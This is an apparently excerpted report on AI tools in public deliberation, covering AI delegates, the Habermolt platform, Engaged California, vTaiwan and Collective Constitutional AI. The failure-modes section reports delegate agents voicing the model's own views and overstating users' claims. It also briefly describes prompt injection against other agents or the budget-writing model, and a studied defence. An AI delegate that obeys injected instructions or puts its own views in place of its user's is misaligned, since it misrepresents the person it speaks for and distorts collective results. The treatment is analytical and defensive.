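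Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the final budget in every discussion, so some of these effects may reflect how that model weighs its input. A different Policy Writer might be less influenced by length or by who spoke last.

### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers then recruited real people through Prolific and published their hypotheses in advance. After excluding 68 people who failed an attention check, they had 746. Everyone tried three processes in random order, each on a randomly chosen topic in AI policy:

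- In direct discussion, the person argued with four AI agents that played other people.
- With a delegate, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget from that interview and four invented ones.

Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. The main published result is that delegates recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent figure depends on the measure of satisfaction used. The table shows each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, and the last column divides the delegate's lead by that of direct discussion.

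| Measure | Delegate's lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The fairness result is the strongest, because the remaining difference between delegates and direct discussion wasn't statistically significant. People seem to accept delegation as fair even though they like it less.

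In the study's "direct" discussions, one human talked with four AI agents. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents, which would have made direct discussion less appealing. No one in the study tried a discussion among humans only, so it can't show how a delegate compares with a meeting of neighbours. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a human discussion.

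Participants preferred speaking for themselves, even though they generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. How accurate they thought it was explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction, so more accurate agents might not close it. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", which greater accuracy wouldn't change.

People also changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 with a delegate. These similar averages don't establish that people learn nearly as much from sending a delegate, because people often give different figures when they answer the same question twice, and the study had no group that simply answered twice. The difference of 1.5 points is better evidence than either average, and it favours taking part directly.

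### Delegates on a public platform

Habermolt lets people leave their AI delegates running. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written profile, called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open discussions and joins those for which it judges that it has enough information, so the user needn't know about any particular discussion. A user can also send the agent to a specific discussion, which starts an interview on that topic.

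To test how well users' views came through, the researchers used software that scores how similar texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views than those who don't. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", an opening that 36 people are unlikely to have all chosen.

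To combine their opinions, agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. *Habermolt* compares this process with nine other methods in ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents and how easily an official could act on it. The first column gives the share of agents who, according to a judge, were better represented by the statement than by a plain AI draft.

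| Statement | Represented agents better than a plain draft (judge 1 / judge 2) | Ease of acting on it, 1 to 5 (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the agents' vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| AI draft from a prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical. The first judge's scores support this, but the second judge rated the specific draft almost as representative and much more practical. Both judges rated the drafts without consulting users.

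Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them one contribution that may misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Those who made corrections often toned down the agent's claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". The agents may overstate users' views partly because their instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid words such as "however".

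### Four ways a delegate can fail

**The agent expresses the model's views.** A model can write a fluent paragraph about buses even when the person's profile doesn't mention them. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. A convener can test for this by running Chloe's agent twice, once with her profile and once with an empty one. If both versions write much the same, her profile contributed nothing, and the agent should interview her or abstain. Using many different models may not help. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents.

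**Some delegates have more influence than others.** The platform can easily fix part of this by giving every agent the same model and word limit, asking every person for figures during the interview, and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, speaking budgets that would let each agent choose when to use a fixed number of turns, such as ten. Stubbornness is harder to regulate. Participants with less cooperative agents liked delegation more relative to direct discussion, so people have a reason to ask for such agents. If everyone did, nobody would gain an advantage and the agents would make fewer compromises.

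A person could also write instructions for other agents or for the Policy Writer, a technique called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), uses data from a British experiment to simulate such attacks on AI-written consensus statements. It also examines a defence that detects injected instructions, converts opinions into a fixed structure and trains the model to resist manipulation.

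**An agent's information goes out of date.** Elif opposes closing Market Street because of her mother's medicine, but she may change her mind when the pharmacy starts to deliver. Her agent will keep opposing the closure until she tells it that her view has changed. Habermolt would then correct only the agent's future contributions, so she would have to find and change the old ones herself. The platform also can't distinguish a change of mind from a corrected error. It could ask her which it is, put an expiry date on each recorded view, and link each contribution to the part of her profile it came from, so that correcting that part would update every contribution based on it.

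Public opinion as a whole changes more slowly than individual opinions do. Bang and colleagues found that an earlier result for the same poll question, usually from about 12 days before, was as informative as 286 respondents, and far more informative than any model's unaided prediction. Individual changes of opinion can cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help someone whose own delegate is out of date.

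**Users may not check what their agents say.** The 83 Habermolt users who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A convener could count only opinions that users have approved, but that would exclude most of the people delegation was meant to include. The convener could instead ask a random sample of users for their own answers and use the difference between those and their agents' answers to correct the total.

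Suppose 10,000 delegates vote on late buses and 62 per cent say yes. The convener then asks 400 of their owners, chosen at random, and 53 per cent say yes, compared with 61 per cent of those owners' delegates. In this sample the delegates overstated support by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8, or 54 per cent. If one delegate in five voted differently from its owner, the margin of error is about four points. The 400 owners' answers alone would give a margin of about five points, so the other 9,600 delegates add very little precision on a single yes-or-no question.

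### Whether to use them at all

The argument for delegates is stronger when there are many questions, or when the details of a proposal still have to be worked out. A nurse on night shifts can't attend 50 discussions, and without a delegate she will have no say in most of them. Anthis and colleagues also see a role for delegates on technical subjects that most people would need a lot of training to understand, and on decisions that depend on information a company or government can't publish. They recommend using delegates to amplify what people say rather than to replace them. An elected councillor speaks for thousands of people who have never told the councillor what they want, so a delegate that has talked with one person for ten minutes may represent that person better.

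The argument about confidential information has a weakness, because the nurse couldn't see what her agent had seen and so couldn't judge whether it had argued well for her. Delegates also don't reach people who ignore every invitation, since creating a delegate starts with an interview. They may worsen self-selection, because a keen resident who used to attend two meetings could now be present in 50, while a neighbour who never signed up would still be absent from all 50.

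Opponents of any delegation also argue, as Enríquez and colleagues do, that people change their minds and come to understand each other only by taking part. Another objection is that delegation lacks legitimacy. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that polling means asking real people. *Habermolt* warns that agents could distort a result while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never notice. In the experiment, 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

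These objections are decisive against replacing a citizens' assembly or a vote with delegates. They are weaker against letting the nurse's agent speak in a discussion she would otherwise miss, as long as she can see what it said and nobody counts her as having attended. A council that reports "10,000 residents took part" should say how many spoke for themselves, how many approved what their delegate said, and how many never looked at it.

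## Tying the result to a decision

A council can promise to read the result, respond to it publicly, put it on the agenda of a meeting that can act, or be bound by it. Reporting that "10,000 residents took part" doesn't tell residents what the council will do with their answers. The more a council promises, the better its method has to be, because it has less freedom to correct a mistake afterwards.

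If a council promises to read the results, it needs a short summary that links back to the original answers. Skewed turnout does limited harm in this case, since a careful reader can allow for it. But outsiders can't tell whether the council has kept its promise, because they can't distinguish a councillor who studied the summary from one who skimmed it.

To answer in public, the council needs priorities it can accept or refuse. It can agree to "Make Market Street pleasant" without changing anything, but "Exempt taxis from any closure" requires a decision. The list also has to be short. Warren County could hardly have answered each of its 2,370 popular ideas.

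A council that promises to put citizens' statements on its agenda needs to set a rule in advance for which statements qualify. For example, it might debate the three statements with the highest group-informed consensus among those with at least 200 votes. Once campaigners know the rule, they will try to get their own statements to qualify, so fake accounts become a bigger danger.

A binding promise also needs lawful, specific options with stated costs, and a plan for close results. Suppose a random sample of 800 residents backs the Saturday closure by 52 to 48 per cent. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a second sample could easily go the other way. The council could require 55 per cent support, or let every resident vote on the final text.

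### Six levels of power

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for how much power an authority hands over, inspired by the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. They wrote it for AI companies and regulators, but it also suits a town council. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the public process does | On Market Street |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council decides alone |
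| L1 | Informs the authority | Residents ask for fewer cars, and the council interprets that as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand | The street closes on Saturdays unless two-thirds of councillors object within 60 days |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the remit | The street closes unless the closure turns out to be unlawful |
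| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and binds | Any street scheme above £1 million triggers a residents' decision |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run, with checks and balances | Residents' bodies set the trigger and the rules |

Promises to read a result, answer it or put it on an agenda all count as L1, because the council can still do what it wants with the result. Residents would find these three promises very different, but the scale ranks them equally. The scale is more useful for drawing attention to L2, which many councils may never have considered. A council that doesn't want to follow a result has to reject it openly at L2, whereas at L1 it can do nothing.

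The levels measure power, and Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately. They warn that giving more power to a process that is easy to manipulate or leaves people uninformed can bind an authority to a bad decision. A process's level also doesn't show how representative it is. The Oversight Board at Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company, which puts them at L1.

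### vTaiwan after the Uber consultation

vTaiwan aimed to do more than inform. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity* (2019) describes it as an open process in which citizens and government met online and in person to reach rough consensus and craft national digital legislation. The 2015 consultation on Uber gave officials something to draft from, such as the agreement on passenger insurance. Taiwan introduced a scheme for app-based taxis in 2016. A government with angry taxi drivers would probably have had to regulate Uber anyway, so it's hard to say how much the consultation contributed. But anyone could compare the new rules with the agreed statements, and researchers have since reanalysed the votes.

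The platform has since lost direct government support, and volunteers now run it as a "civic laboratory", according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. Yang and Bachmann used it this way in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), a field study of methods that connect voting with discussion. Such experiments may improve the method, but they don't give participants any influence over the law.

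Taiwan's Join platform has firmer support because administrative regulations require every ministry to have participation officers, according to archive.tw. Public dialogue is therefore part of somebody's job. An officer can make sure a ministry replies but can't make it agree.

### Engaged California

California began with two pilots in 2025. People affected by the Los Angeles fires helped produce 19 recommendations, and more than 1,450 state employees contributed over 2,500 ideas. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, from the Governor of California, presents the ratio of contributions to participants as evidence that people invest in a process when they "feel genuinely heard". But the employees' ratio is only about 1.7 ideas per person, and people can write down ideas whether or not anyone acts on them. None of these totals measure what the state did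 with the input.

The statewide exercise on AI and work opened on 7 May 2026 with a promise that the feedback would "inform and guide" policymakers. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Small-group discussions followed. The state planned to choose their members by lottery from participants who had expressed interest, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. Government Technology reports that staff use a language model to search the comments and sort them for the final report. Engaged California counts over 2,700 participants, about a third as many as in Bowling Green's town hall.

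Two weeks after the launch, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs. It told the named agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" into a series of reviews. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) notes that the order doesn't have the force of law. The wording also lets each agency decide what is practicable.

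The timetable made the findings harder to use. The state released them on 13 October.

| Step | Deadline | Time from the release of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Review of research on AI's effect on jobs | 19 August | 8 weeks earlier |
| Legislature passes bills | 31 August | 6 weeks earlier |
| Governor signs or vetoes bills | 30 September | 13 days earlier |
| Reviews of collective bargaining and job training | 15 October | 2 days later |
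| Recommendations on severance and retraining | 17 November | 5 weeks later |

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that Newsom announced new protections for workers on the last day for signing bills. Officials could have read the questionnaire answers from July onwards, so participants may have had some influence before the report appeared, though the dates alone can't show whether they did. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the response will be up to his successor, who made no promises to participants.

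The findings also fit the order poorly. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None is specifically about jobs, so an agency reviewing severance pay could honestly say it found no practicable use for a finding about data centres.

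A new law should make the next exercise easier to check. It makes Engaged California a statutory programme from January 2027 (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). Legislative leaders and the Secretary of Government Operations will choose the topics, which must be ones the state could reasonably act on. Outside funders may not take part in choosing the topic or in the deliberation. Every February, a report to the legislature's budget committee must cover whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped with the problem.

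The law requires agencies to help with outreach and supply data, but they don't have to act on a recommendation or explain why they rejected it. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026) estimated that the required help could cost agencies more than $150,000 a year in total, which the bill doesn't fund. The law therefore doesn't guarantee the programme any influence, though it does protect it from what happened to vTaiwan.

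### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. Participants proposed principles and judged each other's. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles in training a model it released.

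Ovadya and colleagues grade this as arguably a move from L0 to L1. With the same participants and votes, it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the principles. A binding promise to adopt them would have made it L3. They mention OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, as another early experiment.

Outsiders have particular trouble checking a decision about training. A resident can see whether a street is closed, but a principle used in training only makes some behaviour more likely. Anthropic could sincerely adopt "be fair to everyone" and still produce an unfair model. To measure the effect of the public's principles, outsiders would need to compare models trained with and without them, and only the company can supply both.

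| | vTaiwan on Uber | Engaged California on AI | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants were offered | A part in crafting digital legislation | A report to inform policy, which agencies would use where practicable | Input to an experiment, with no advance rule for accepting it |
| What followed | A scheme for app-based taxis | A report, after the main deadlines for new laws | A research model, and one clause in a released model |
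| Who could check | Anyone who read the rules and the agreed statements | Legislators, if the new yearly report covers it | Mainly Anthropic |

### When people lose

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people who don't get their way still accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from others strengthens this consent. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. However people voted, the software announced the opposite outcome.

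Before the announcement, about half the participants explored a display like Agora's, with recordings of people from across the range of opinion. Separately, an AI had interviewed about half the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Among people who hadn't been interviewed, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this narrowly missed the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Support for the policies themselves barely changed, so people seem to have become more accepting of the decisions without agreeing with them more.

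The interview on its own made people feel more heard (by 0.51) but didn't significantly raise their trust. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. That should worry conveners, because most real participants put some effort into what they submit.

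The experiment also shows how easily a convener could create false trust. The researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance and selected the recordings so that average support in the display matched the result. One participant suspected that the vote percentages "were not real", but hearing their own voice among the recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine. A council could fix a real decision and select recordings in the same way, so a survey in which most people on the losing side call the process fair isn't evidence that it was.

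The study included only volunteers, so it can't show how many people stay away when they learn that AI is involved. A convener could find out by mentioning AI in a random half of the invitations and comparing the response rates. The convener should then tell everyone who accepts about the AI before they start.

### Discovering what people want, and deciding

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) say these tools should help people discover what they have in common, but should not be used for binding decisions. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that measures it, since different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The output of any such system is therefore one reasonable picture among several. They say a group should use it as a compass to find its way, not as a fixed marker.

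Revel and Pénigaud take a division of labour from Habermas. Citizens discover problems and reasons through informal public debate, while parliaments, courts and agencies make binding decisions and justify them to citizens. AI summaries belong with the informal debate. Revel and Pénigaud also warn against using them to rationalise political outcomes after the fact. A council would be doing this if it signed the contract for closing Market Street and then commissioned a summary showing public support.

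Their first objection to binding use is that people can consent only to rules they understand. People can see how "one person, one vote" treats them as equals, but they can't see how a language model weighs 5,000 answers. Second, somebody has to answer for a decision. A councillor can lose an election, but a model has nothing at stake and will produce plausible reasons for almost any output. Finally, if people came to regard a system as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to object, and they would no longer be governing themselves even if the system's decisions were good.

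The argument about consent applies less to vote counts than to summaries. Anyone with the ballots and project costs can repeat Aarau's equal-shares calculation. Revel and Pénigaud themselves classify Polis as interpretable and the Habermas Machine as only somewhat interpretable. The rating for Polis seems generous, since Gelauff couldn't recover its reported groups from the exported data.

Ovadya and colleagues argue for giving results real force. They think an authority has a stronger moral reason to share power when its decision imposes costs on others, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the stakes justify the expense of a public process. Elif, for example, can't opt out of the closure of Market Street. They also expect binding processes to help companies and governments settle controversial questions, because people are more likely to accept an outcome the authority couldn't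 dictate.

Revel and Pénigaud recommend non-binding use, but their own warning is another argument for giving the result some force. An official who is free to ignore a result is also free to cite it only when it supports a decision already taken. A promise made before anyone knows the result removes much of that temptation. They also acknowledge the objection that deliberation means weighing what to do, so discussion without a decision isn't really deliberation.

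The two positions are closer than they look, and Revel co-wrote both papers. In the processes that Ovadya and colleagues describe, a representative group of people makes the decision. Revel and Pénigaud object mainly to treating a system's output as the decision. A council could satisfy most of both arguments by using software to draft a proposal from residents' answers, having a randomly selected panel amend and vote on it, and promising to carry out the panel's text unless councillors veto it in public. The decision's authority would then come from the panel's vote, and voters could still hold councillors accountable for a veto at the next election.

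That would cost more than a summary, and it suits some decisions better than others. A six-month trial of Saturday closures is cheap and reversible, so L2 or even L3 carries little risk. Wheelchair access is a right, so the council should use residents' answers about it only to learn where the barriers are.

### What to publish

Outsiders can hold a convener to its promise only if they can see what it promised and what it did.

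| Publish | What to include | What others can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Question and promise | The exact wording, who chose it, and which decision it feeds into by what date | Whether the convener changed the subject or the promise |
| Recruitment | How many people it invited, how many started and finished, and what it paid them | Who is missing |
| Code | Software versions, routing settings, model names and prompts | Whether the same data give the same result |
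| Data | Statements, votes and any weights | Whether another method gives different priorities |
| Moderation log | Each removed statement or account, with the date and reason | Whether the convener removed its critics |
| Response | An answer to each priority | Whether the convener kept its promise |

Organizers should publish the question, the promise and the rule for selecting priorities before the first participant arrives. California's new yearly report will cover the topic, the platform and recruitment, but it doesn't have to include code, votes or a moderation log.

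Vote data can identify people even without names. Thirty agree-or-disagree votes can form more than a billion patterns, so nearly every row in a file of 5,000 people could be unique. A neighbour who knows Chloe's views on a dozen statements might find her row and read the rest of her votes. To reduce this risk, the council can publish only the totals for each statement and give the full file to independent researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

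The response takes the most work, and participants are likely to care about it most. An invented example for the town centre might look like this:

| Priority | Answer | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the buses until midnight | Accepted in part | The budget covers Fridays and Saturdays | Starts on 1 March, with passenger figures in September |
| Exempt taxis from any closure | Accepted | Some residents can't reach the pharmacy without one | Goes into the draft traffic order in May |
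| Build a second car park | Refused | It would cost £4 million, and the first is a third empty on most days | Residents can challenge the figures until 30 June |

The refusal is useful because it gives a reason that residents can dispute, which an entry that said only "noted" or "under consideration" would not. Each next step should also name the office responsible, so the promise doesn't lapse when the person who made it leaves.
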